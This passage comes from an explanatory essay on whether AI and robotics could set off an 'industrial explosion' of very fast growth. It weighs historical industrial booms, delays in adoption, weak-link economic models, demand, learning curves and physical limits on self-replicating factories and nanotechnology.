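|---|---|---|---|
| US machine tools, by value | $200 million (1939) | $1.3 billion (1942) | 13 months |
| US aircraft, including some civil ones | 12,800 (1940) | 96,300 (1944) | 16 months |
| US electricity | 180 TWh (1940) | 280 TWh (1944) | 6.3 years |
| US steel | 67 million short tons (1940) | 90 million (1944) | 9.5 years |
| Chinese steel | 129 million tonnes (2000) | 639 million (2010) | 4.3 years |
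| Chinese electricity | 1,356 TWh (2000) | 4,207 TWh (2010) | 6.1 years |
| Chinese solar capacity | 253 GW (2020) | 887 GW (2024) | 2.2 years |

The order in which American industries expanded during the war fits Binder's model. Machine-tool makers expanded early, and their output peaked in 1942, two years before aircraft output. Electricity grew much more slowly. Total output rose by about three quarters between 1940 and 1944, so even in wartime, with aircraft production doubling every 16 months, the whole economy did not double in four years.

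Some wartime advantages would be hard to repeat. In 1940 about one American worker in seven was unemployed, so factories could hire quickly. Carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and used their plants for weapons. Binder's planner has less room to convert factories this way because people keep consuming as much as before. But a government that wanted faster growth might order people to go without cars, as a wartime government can.

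China is a harder case for Binder. It invested more than 40% of its output for most of the 2000s and could hire well over 100 million workers from the countryside, yet its electricity output took six years to double. Plentiful labour and high investment were not enough for annual doublings, partly because much of the money went into housing, roads and railways, which a robot workforce would need less. Chinese workers also had to learn new jobs, while an AI could copy a skill from one machine to all similar ones.

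Binder's first doubling, which takes 4.3 years, is therefore somewhat faster than either country managed for electricity. The next takes 2.3 years, and no large country has doubled its whole power supply that quickly. Chinese solar capacity has grown that fast, but it started as a small part of the supply and produces less electricity per gigawatt than a coal plant.

A company can build one factory much faster than a whole industry can expand. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai plant in January 2019, took 168 days to build it by its own count, and delivered the first cars at the end of December. The plant delivered about 484,000 cars in 2021 and 948,000 in 2023. Tesla could build quickly because the steel, presses and robots came from existing suppliers. If every industry tried to double at once, those suppliers would need new factories too.

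### Would firms adopt the machines quickly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their joint work, describe four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, early users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, a method that works in a demonstration may be too unreliable to sell, and a firm may have to change how it divides up work to use a good product.

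Narayanan notes that in 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These figures are a poor guide to current use, but they show that many people can use a technology without relying on it for much of their work. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in the workplace, concludes from earlier research on technologies with many uses that firms have to experiment, make other investments and reorganise before they get much value, so use often spreads gradually inside them.

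Older technologies show how long this can take. The historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power brought large economic gains only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine (cited in IMF, 2025). Factory electrification, Narayanan's example, took about 40 years. At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same overhead shafts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Brooks thinks a technology takes decades, essentially a human lifetime, to spread far enough to reshape the world economy.

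Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a more capable AI would not remove many of these obstacles. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious cost. A better AI can design a replacement, but airlines, unions, regulators and politicians still have to agree on it.

AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes a 2023 survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. The 69-year gap is weak evidence about the actual delay, because the median date for full automation had been 2164 a year earlier, and changing the wording of such questions can move the answers by 10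 to 15 years.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, because a firm could give them a task without first rebuilding its business. He points out that people have adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count people who have access to AI or have tried it, not those who have changed how they work.

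Binder's stronger point is that a slow start would delay an industrial explosion without preventing it. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, he argues, so a few more years make little difference. The history of electrification gives him some support. Old factories were slow to reorganise, but builders of new ones could design them around electric motors from the start. Most factories in an industrial explosion would be new, so a few ambitious companies could start the explosion while most existing firms changed slowly.

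Those companies would still need land, grid connections and permits for each new plant. If approval took an extra two years every time, it would reduce the growth rate, as a construction lag does, as well as delay the start. Binder is therefore right about one-time delays, such as learning to run the first automated factory, but not about delays that every later factory also faces.

### Could countries choose to hold back?

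Binder expects regulation to slow automation but doubts that any country could keep it out for long. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology, and they would always be tempted to break the agreement.

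But countries have held back useful technologies for decades. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. France built reactors for much of that time and now gets about two thirds of its electricity from them. The United States was under little pressure to follow because it had coal and gas at similar prices. The European Union has kept out most genetically modified crops since the late 1990s, while American farmers have used them for nearly all their maize and soybeans. European farmers lost some income, but not enough to change the balance of power.

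These cases show that countries sometimes hold back despite competition, but those that went ahead gained only a modest advantage. The advantage would be far larger in an economy that doubled every year. Binder calculates that a two-year lead would then mean four times the production, compared with only 6% more at 3% annual growth. During the slower first doubling, a two-year lead would mean roughly 40% more production. Governments might feel little pressure to go ahead at first, but the pressure would increase as growth sped up.

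Some writers doubt that an early lead would last. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that leading in electricity did not let anyone dominate the world, and that all developed countries now have it. An article in Lawfare predicts that AI capabilities will spread even faster than weapons technology has, so a temporary lead would bring little reward. Astral Codex Ten's argument assumes that AI is no more important than electricity, which Binder disputes. Lawfare's argument applies better to software and designs than to factories. A rival could copy a robot's design in a day but would need years to build the factories, and if both economies then doubled at the same rate, the leader would stay four times as large.

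An agreement to hold back could also fail if some countries cheated. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. An industrial explosion would be harder to hide, because mines, power stations and construction sites show up in satellite images. Governments could also restrict the supply of advanced chips by controlling exports of ASML's EUV machines. That would work best early on, before other countries had enough older chips or had learned to make EUV machines themselves.

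## Why do many economists expect much slower growth?

Even without political resistance, many economists doubt that AI would make the economy grow ten times faster. Their main reason is that producing almost anything takes many tasks, and machines will probably learn some of them much later than others. A task that stays slow while the others speed up is a weak link.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this idea into a model of AI in 2017. Matt Clancy explained it in words in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Suppose that inventing enough to raise incomes by 2% a year takes a huge number of different tasks, all of them necessary. Inventions get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more hours every year. Machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Each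 remaining task then gets about 1% more people, which is just enough to keep growth at 2%.

In this model, machines do more and more of the work without speeding up growth. Clancy thinks this is roughly what happened in the 20th century. Machines took over much of the work in docks, factories and offices, while American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. In the model, growth speeds up only if machines take over tasks much faster than before, or take over every task.

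Weak links also take up a growing share of spending. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many musicians as it did in the 18th century. Musicians' pay has to rise along with factory workers' pay, or people would stop becoming musicians, so concerts get more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming, by contrast, shrank to a small part of the economy after machines took over ploughing and harvesting.

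A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. But the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, Jones and Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They take this as a sign that extra computing can't easily make up for a shortage of other things. In a model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines as a whole can still gain a larger share of income if they take over new tasks quickly enough.

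### What if 95% of the work became free?

In a hypothetical economy, there are 100 equally important tasks, with one worker on each. AI begins doing as much of 95 of these tasks as the economy needs, and their workers move to the five tasks that only people can do, which now have 20 workers each. If tasks can't substitute for one another at all, every product needs a fixed amount of each task, so output rises 20-fold.

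Usually some substitution is possible. A restaurant that is short of cooks can buy more prepared ingredients, for example. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, output in this economy is

*Y* = 1 / (average of 1/*x*)

where *x* is the amount of each task compared with today. The 95 abundant tasks add almost nothing to the average. The other five add 0.05 × 1/20, or 0.0025, so output rises 400-fold.

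For any elasticity *σ* below 1, if a share *f* of tasks still needs people, output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1−*σ*)). If the displaced workers can't move to other tasks, the exponent is *σ*/(1−*σ*) instead, and the gain is much smaller. With *f* at 5%, the two formulas give these increases:

| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay idle | Workers move to the last 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | 20-fold |
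| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use the formula without movement in some of their examples. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, so even an infinite amount of it would raise GDP by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 20% at their preferred elasticity of 0.3. But this leaves out what the office workers would do next. If they moved into manual work and doubled that workforce, the same kind of calculation gives an increase of nearly 50%.

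The 400-fold figure has the opposite problem, because it depends on a practically unlimited supply of the automated tasks. Output would rise 83-fold if those tasks became 100 times as plentiful, and only about tenfold if they became ten times as plentiful. That much work would still require building the chips, power stations and robots to do it. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

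Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about growth. A 400-fold rise in output over 23 years would mean growth of about 30% a year, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth. Over a century, the same rise would mean about 6% a year, and a 20-fold rise would mean only 3%, close to the world economy's current rate. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how soon machines could take over the remaining tasks.

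### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford tried to measure how fast machines have taken over tasks. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries, and in private business as a whole, and to judge how far machines had automated each task at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

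Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official figures on output, labour and capital. They found that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. They also calculated that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had not taken over any more tasks. The tasks still done by people would have held back everything else.

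Jones and Tonetti then simulated future growth with a model in which research produces better machines, which take over more tasks, including tasks in research. This speeds up growth, but slowly. In the January 2026 version of the paper, output would be only 4% higher in 2040 than if growth had stayed constant, and 19% higher in 2060. For the March version, they lowered the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.3, among other changes, and the gain by 2060 fell to 13%. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Even if people always had to do the last 3% of tasks, the results would look the same for the next 75 years.

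The March version also includes a much faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could have infinite income, but the result shows that weak links may only delay very fast growth. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, gives a growth rate of 13% in 2040 for Jones's fastest case, a figure that perhaps comes from a newer version of the paper. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, because of earlier automation.

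In January, Jones and Tonetti warned that ChatGPT's estimates of the automation rate were the "weak link" in their own results. They still relied on them in March. When they halved the estimated rate, the gap between the improvement of machines and of people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The long-run forecast is sensitive too. They measure the strength of the feedback between research and automation roughly as

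Φ = (*h* + *x*/(1 − *σ*)) / *g*

Here *h* is how fast people get better at their tasks (0.5% a year), *x* is the automation rate and *g* is economic growth (3%). Growth eventually explodes if Φ is greater than 1. An automation rate of 1.7% gives a Φ of 0.98, and a rate of 1.8% gives 1.02. ChatGPT's estimate of automation over 70 years is very unlikely to be that precise. The forecast for the next few decades depends less on the exact rate, because growth speeds up slowly on either side of the threshold.

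*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links, the slow tasks that limit output however fast the others become. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that machines would have to take over the vast majority of these tasks before growth sped up. For example, a computer can solve equations almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth solving. The bigger question is whether past automation is a good guide to AGI. Jones and Tonetti use the computer industry as their example of fast automation, but even there people had to design a new machine or program for each kind of task.

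Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is lower still, with AI adding less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. He started from studies suggesting that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the economy, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use for only about a quarter of that. AI would therefore affect about 5% of tasks, and with average savings of about 15% on those tasks, productivity would rise by roughly 0.7% in total. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate.

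Acemoglu estimated the effect of language models and image recognition over ten years. He did not consider robots that could do most physical work, so we can't use his figure to predict what would happen if engineers built them. His estimate still shows how much any forecast depends on the share of tasks that AI affects.

### How soon would machines take over the last tasks?

Clancy and Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10% to 20%.

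Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of automation. Crops take time to grow. If nobody has recorded how to do a job, an AI might have to learn it at the pace of an apprentice. People go to concerts to see human musicians, and many professions require a licence. Some work cancels out other work, as when rival companies advertise against each other, so better AI on both sides may add little. Clancy doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but together they probably would, in his view.

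Besiroglu replied that weak links attract investment. If AI made office work very cheap, manufacturing and construction would become relatively expensive, and investors would make more money by automating them. They could also pay to avoid delays. For example, a company could test dozens of rocket designs at once instead of launching one, seeing it fail and trying another a year later.

Clancy objected that firms have always had a reason to automate expensive work, yet growth hasn't sped up. Besiroglu thought past automation was slow because each machine did a small part of a job and firms had to reorganise around it, whereas an AI that could do whatever a person can would take over many jobs at once. He expected developers to have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough for the first 20%.

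That argument is stronger for office work than for physical work. More computing power may produce a better robot-control model, but companies still have to build the robots, and so far they have trained each one for a single factory station at a time. If robots keep learning jobs that way, automation will look more like it did on the docks and assembly lines in Clancy's history. Besiroglu's comparison with software becomes more convincing if one model learns to control most machines in most factories.

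Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, unreliable AI and a preference for human services. They rate each one as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They take slow automation more seriously than most of the other objections. They calculate that even a 10,000-fold rise in output would not count as explosive if it took 80 years, since growth would average about 12% a year. But they consider 30 to 40 years the longest plausible time between AI's first large effects and full automation.

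Growth would also be uneven if machines took over tasks at a steady pace. At an elasticity of 0.5, going from 90% to 95% automation would quadruple output, just as automating the first 50% had. An economy could therefore grow slowly for decades and then very fast as machines took over the last tasks. Clancy could be right about most of that period and Besiroglu about the end.

The two sides also choose different elasticities. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on studies of how easily American firms replace workers with capital, which give values between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that these studies overstate how well tasks substitute for each other. When wages rise, firms also give some human tasks to machines, which makes capital look like a better substitute than it would if no tasks changed hands. This is a good reason to prefer their lower value. But even at 0.3, output would rise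 72-fold in the 95% example if workers moved, enough for 16 years of 30% growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI could do nearly everything, the odds of explosive growth this century would be about even, and they consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. These figures are judgements, because nobody can calculate the chance that regulators or customers will insist on human workers. Newer models don't settle whether growth would explode. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), it can do so despite weak links if automation is fast enough.

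The two sides would disagree much less if machines could do every task. Once no task needs people, growth explodes even in Jones and Tonetti's model, as it does in some of the models Trammell and Korinek reviewed. But Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will be able to do everything for at least several decades. Their examples of work that may still need people include looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

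Every task in Jones and Tonetti's model contributes to a single total, so the model doesn't separate work that steel mills and robot factories need, such as rewiring, from work they can run without, such as teaching kindergarten. A shortage of electricians could hold back an industry of machines, but a shortage of kindergarten teachers could hold down GDP in the model without slowing Binder's factories.

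### Can factories boom while GDP barely grows?

GDP adds up different goods by their prices, so a product that becomes very cheap counts for less. Suppose that people spend 20% of their income on manufactured goods and 80% on services that only people can provide, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. If the output of goods doubled every year, it would grow 100-fold in less than seven years. With no growth in services, GDP would rise by only 25% over the whole period:

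1 / (0.2/100 + 0.8) = 1.25

By then goods would make up about 0.25% of spending, so doubling their output again would hardly change GDP. Clancy similarly argues that if demand for a product doesn't expand dramatically, explosive progress in making it will mostly make it cheap, and it will "no longer count for much of GDP".

The low GDP figure in this example would be right. If 100 times as many goods can't replace a nurse or a teacher, people may be only modestly better off. GDP misses some benefits, such as free online content, but Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting this content would have added just 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

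GDP would be a poor guide for other purposes. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that energy use, chip production and military strength could all grow explosively even if people's preference for human services held back GDP. A general assessing the threat from a neighbouring country would count its drones and missiles, however cheap they had become.

The example also assumes people buy the goods for their own use. But GDP also includes investment, so if companies spent most of their income on new machines, manufacturing would remain a large part of the economy and GDP would grow quickly. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, nearly all spare output becomes new capital. How far GDP falls behind physical output therefore depends on who buys the goods and how they use them.

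### Who would buy it all?

A common objection to predictions of very fast growth is that robots don't buy goods, and the workers they replace lose the wages they would have spent on what the robots make. Companies that expected weak sales would then stop building factories, even if they had the technology to build more.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a study of this risk, takes as its central assumption that AI could eventually do 60% of tasks, and assumes that firms would use it for 80% of those. AI would then do about 48% of all tasks, and people would still earn wages for the rest. Under full automation, production would require no paid human work.

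The money from a sale still goes to someone, though. If it no longer goes to workers, it goes to the owners of the machines and, through taxes, to governments. Total spending falls short only if they don't spend or invest it.

Owners could invest their earnings. A steelmaker can sell to a robot maker, which sells to a mining company, which sells ore to the steelmaker. Companies would buy much of the output in an industrial explosion, so it would never reach consumers. But companies invest because they expect customers later. Memory makers are already expanding cautiously in case demand falls. Owners of automated factories could also lose confidence in future demand, and investment would then fall quickly.

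Governments could also buy a lot, whether or not consumers had money. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States devoted about 40% of its output to the war. In an arms race, each country's purchases give its rivals a reason to buy more, so demand could keep growing long after people had all the cars and houses they wanted. This would keep factories busy, but it wouldn't make anyone richer and could end in a war.

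People also have many unmet needs. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that giving everyone the living standard of their own country's richest residents would raise GDP by orders of magnitude in most countries, without any new technology. In the forum post *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an engineer who builds AI systems argues that nobody would know what to do with ten houses and ten aeroplanes, but people might want ever better hospitals and medical equipment. Much of the cost of a machine such as an MRI scanner comes from skilled labour, which AI could make cheaper. But a hospital also needs people to look after its patients, so the same weak links would make some of this demand hard to meet.

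The people with the greatest needs have the least money. If they also lost their wages, they would need shares in the machines or government payments to buy the extra output. Without either, construction robots could stand idle while billions of people needed houses.

Even generous payments might not keep demand high enough for long. Binder estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's standard of living would take at least ten times today's output. An economy that doubled every year would pass that level in just over three years. After that, unless people found many new things to want, growth would depend increasingly on demand from investors and governments.

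## Would growth keep speeding up, and where would it stop?

If customers or governments kept buying, automated industry might grow faster every year. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, and cheaper robots could multiply faster. Forethought estimates that the stock of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

### How an equation reaches infinity

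The middle of that range, three doublings, is enough to produce an impossible result. Let *K* be the stock of machines as a multiple of its starting size, *g*₀ the growth rate at the start, and *d* the number of times the stock must double before the growth rate doubles. Then

*g* = *g*₀ × *K*^(1/*d*)

and *K* becomes infinite after

*T* = *d* / *g*₀

years. If the machines double every year at first, *g*₀ is 0.69, so a *d* of 3 gives infinity after 4.3 years. A *d* of 5 only delays it to 7.2 years. The table follows the case where *d* is 3.

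| Doublings so far | Stock of machines | Years since the start | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 | 2.2 | 6 months |
| 6 | 64 | 3.2 | 3 months |
| 12 | About 4,100 | 4.1 | 23 days |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 4.3 | 9 hours |
| 45 | About 35 trillion | 4.3 | 16 minutes |

After the 45th doubling, the equation predicts infinitely many more doublings in the next 70 minutes. No factory could double that fast, because metal takes time to cool and parts take time to travel between machines. The equation assumes that halving a machine's cost always halves the time it takes to reproduce, and the infinite result shows that this assumption must fail somewhere.

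A fixed construction lag is enough to keep output from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose an economy doubles about once a year, and new capital always takes half a year to come into use. If its machines became 1,000 times as productive, its doubling time would fall to 27 days, compared with about six hours if there were no lag.

Research has a similar limit. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell criticised models in which progress becomes infinitely fast as the number of researchers rises. He gave the example of engineers trying to speed up an assembly line. More engineers would make faster progress, but even infinitely many could improve the line only so much in five minutes.

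A real trend has already departed from a curve of this kind. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. It reached infinity on 13 November 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts. The equation was

*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* the year. Von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. The date marked the point where the equation stopped making physical sense, according to Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026).

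The equation did well for three decades, and in the 1970s and 1980s it was closer to the truth than many demographers' projections. The population fell behind it from about 1993. For 2020 the equation gives about 27 billion people, when there were just under 8 billion. Growth slowed because people were having fewer children, which the equation did not take into account, and not because the world had run out of food or space. Accelerating growth can therefore last for a long time and still end well before it meets a physical limit.

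### What do learning curves show?

A learning curve describes how the cost of making one unit falls each time total production doubles. Forethought had no reliable data for robots, so it collected figures for other industries. The last column of the table gives these figures as the saving from each doubling.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
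| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data. The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from a study that counted total research spending instead of units produced. Using them for robots therefore assumes that research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Forethought considers this assumption roughly reasonable, because more robots would provide more data and more chances to experiment.

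Forethought's range of one to five doublings leaves out the slowest industries, which matter most if everything has to grow together. If energy equipment needed ten doublings to halve in cost, its growth rate would rise by only about 50% after six doublings. Forethought accepts that one slow-learning type of equipment could hold back the rest if engineers found no replacement for it.

Past cost savings also overstate how much faster machines could reproduce, because they came partly from using fewer workers. In Binder's comparison of old and new production methods, much of the progress since 1947 consisted of replacing workers with machines. Fully automated factories couldn't repeat that saving because they would have no workers left to replace.

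AI might learn more from each machine than people do. If it learned ten times as much, it would learn from the first million robots what people would have learned from ten million. That is equivalent to a little over three extra doublings of cumulative production, but the gain may come only once, after which costs would fall along the same curve as before. AI would raise the growth rate more if it found methods that human engineers would never have reached.

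Forethought also extrapolated its learning curves to the largest number of robots the Earth could power. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet powered humanoids that each used 100 watts, about as much as a human body, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times as many as companies had ever made, or about 30 doublings. By then the doubling time would be a few days under Forethought's cautious assumptions, a few hours under its middle ones and less than a second under its most optimistic ones.

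The last figure is a good reason not to trust the method over such a long range. The count of 30 doublings is also misleading, because it starts from fewer than 100,000 humanoids, while power stations and steelworks already exist in large numbers. The world's power supply could double only 12 or 13 times before it matched all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so the makers of power equipment would have far fewer doublings to learn from.

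### How fast could machines reproduce?

Learning curves can't show where acceleration stops, so Forethought based its upper limit on growth, a doubling time of days or weeks, on fruit flies and rats. It chose animals with brains because bacteria, which can double in hours, may be too simple to build complicated machines. At 29°C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could in principle become about 200 in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours.

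Animals show that complicated things can reproduce in much less than a year, but they don't set an upper or lower limit on how fast an automated industry could do so. Engineers might beat evolution, which had no reason to find the fastest possible way to reproduce. But a fly gets its sugars and proteins from other organisms, whereas an automated industry has to start from ore and air, so a fly's whole food chain would be a fairer comparison. Flies also can't be directed to build industrial equipment.

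In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates the payback time of a power supply in energy instead of money. That time limits how fast the whole economy can grow, however cheap everything else becomes.

With today's methods, energy would be the slowest part of an electrified economy to reproduce. Solar power stations would take 1.6 years to generate the energy needed to build another set of the same size, counting everything the builders would use. Machine-tool makers would need about a month to produce the tools for a copy of their own industry, and steelworks less than three weeks to produce the steel.

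Binder's solar panel design saves energy by using very little material. Most of the mass of a present-day panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only about a year. Binder replaces the conventional panel with a plastic film, like the sheeting that farmers spread over soil, held down by steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystal that turns light into electricity, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of film weighs 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts on average, so it generates as much energy as it took to make in 28 hours.

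A power supply also needs cables, converters and storage for the night. Binder adds batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. With these and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it. Nearly two thirds of that energy goes into the electrical equipment, mainly the transmission line.

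The factories that make all this take energy to build as well. In a slow-growing economy a smelter's own energy hardly matters, because it is spread over decades of production. If the economy doubles every few weeks, most smelters are new and have made little metal so far. For the system with the long line, Binder's figures give

1 = 10.4*g* + 154*g*²

where *g* is the growth rate per day. The first term covers the energy that goes into the power system and the second the energy that goes into the factories. The solution is 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Processing and construction delays raise that to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, the shortest possible doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at every stage.

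These figures are limits on growth rather than predictions. Binder leaves out the robots, chips, vehicles and other complex machinery that would build the system. He thinks they could well be slower to reproduce, but finds them harder to analyse from basic physics. The earlier evidence on chips supports his caution. An economy that needed four years to open a chip factory would benefit little from a power supply that could double in two weeks, unless it had a huge surplus of chips or could do without the newest ones.

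Some of the power system is also unproven. No company sells solar panels with this combination of perovskite layers at scale, and engineers have tested the battery's catalyst for hundreds of hours, not a year. Binder also relied on Claude's estimates of how light the factories could be. In his design, an aluminium smelter takes 16 days to produce metal containing as much energy as went into the smelter. Today's aluminium industry takes 38 days, so his figure is moderately optimistic.

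### Could machines build things atom by atom?

Much smaller machines might reproduce faster. An arm one tenth as long moves one tenth as far, so at the same speed each movement takes a tenth of the time. Smaller machines also have more surface area relative to their volume for taking in materials and losing heat. Forethought expects the last stage of an industrial explosion to be atomically precise manufacturing, in which very small machines place atoms or molecules exactly as designed.

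Drexler worked out the engineering of such machines in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that they could bond only in the intended place. In *Scientific American* in 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and that there isn't room for enough of the machine's "fingers" to control them all. He added that the fingers, also made of atoms, might stick to whatever they were holding.

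Drexler and Smalley debated the idea in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler replied that his machines did not need a finger for every atom. He cited the ribosome as evidence that molecular machines can build to a plan. Ribosomes assemble a living cell's proteins, including their own, from a small set of building blocks. Smalley answered that such biological machinery works in water and can't make steel or silicon chips. He thought pushing two molecules together was not enough to make them react as intended.

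Smalley had a good case against a machine that could build anything, but his argument has less force against one that performs a few well-chosen reactions, as a ribosome does. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient Drexler's kind of manufacturing might become, and it recommended experiments.

Experiments since then have moved slowly towards what Drexler described. Researchers have used the sharp tip of a scanning microscope to remove single atoms from a surface and to position phosphorus atoms in silicon for experimental computers. Others fold DNA into chosen shapes. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose molecular factory, let alone one that copies itself. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a single tip placing one atom per second would take over 100,000 times the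 age of the universe to place them all. A practical factory would need vast numbers of tips, and self-copying was meant to solve the problem of making them.

AI might find a workable design sooner than people, but it would still have to discover which reactions work. Even a successful design would need energy. Suppose a machine takes 20 megajoules per kilogram to make, a typical minimum for common materials. To copy itself in 1,000 seconds, as Drexler once imagined, the machine would need 20 kilowatts per kilogram, which is the average output of 500 square metres of Binder's film. That film would weigh 50 times as much as the machine it powered, and the system would have to copy the film too.

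Binder similarly concludes that very small machines would still take weeks to double if they stored power overnight and moved it across a country, because they would need ordinary batteries and cables. He can't rule out doublings within several days if the machines did all their work where the sunlight fell.

### Would metals or fuels run out?

Every doubling also uses up some of the best ore. When ore contains half as much metal, miners have to dig up and crush about twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much more mining equipment each tonne of metal would require in a larger economy with today's technology.

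| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, for heat-resistant magnets | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Iridium, for some hydrogen equipment | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Copper is probably the most important of the scarce metals. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, so a tonne of metal now takes about 200 tonnes of rock. People still use nearly all the copper ever mined, so a second economy of the same size would need about as much again. If the economy were ten times its present size, miners would be working ore with about 0.15% copper. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming grains that a mill can separate out, and extracting them could take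 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

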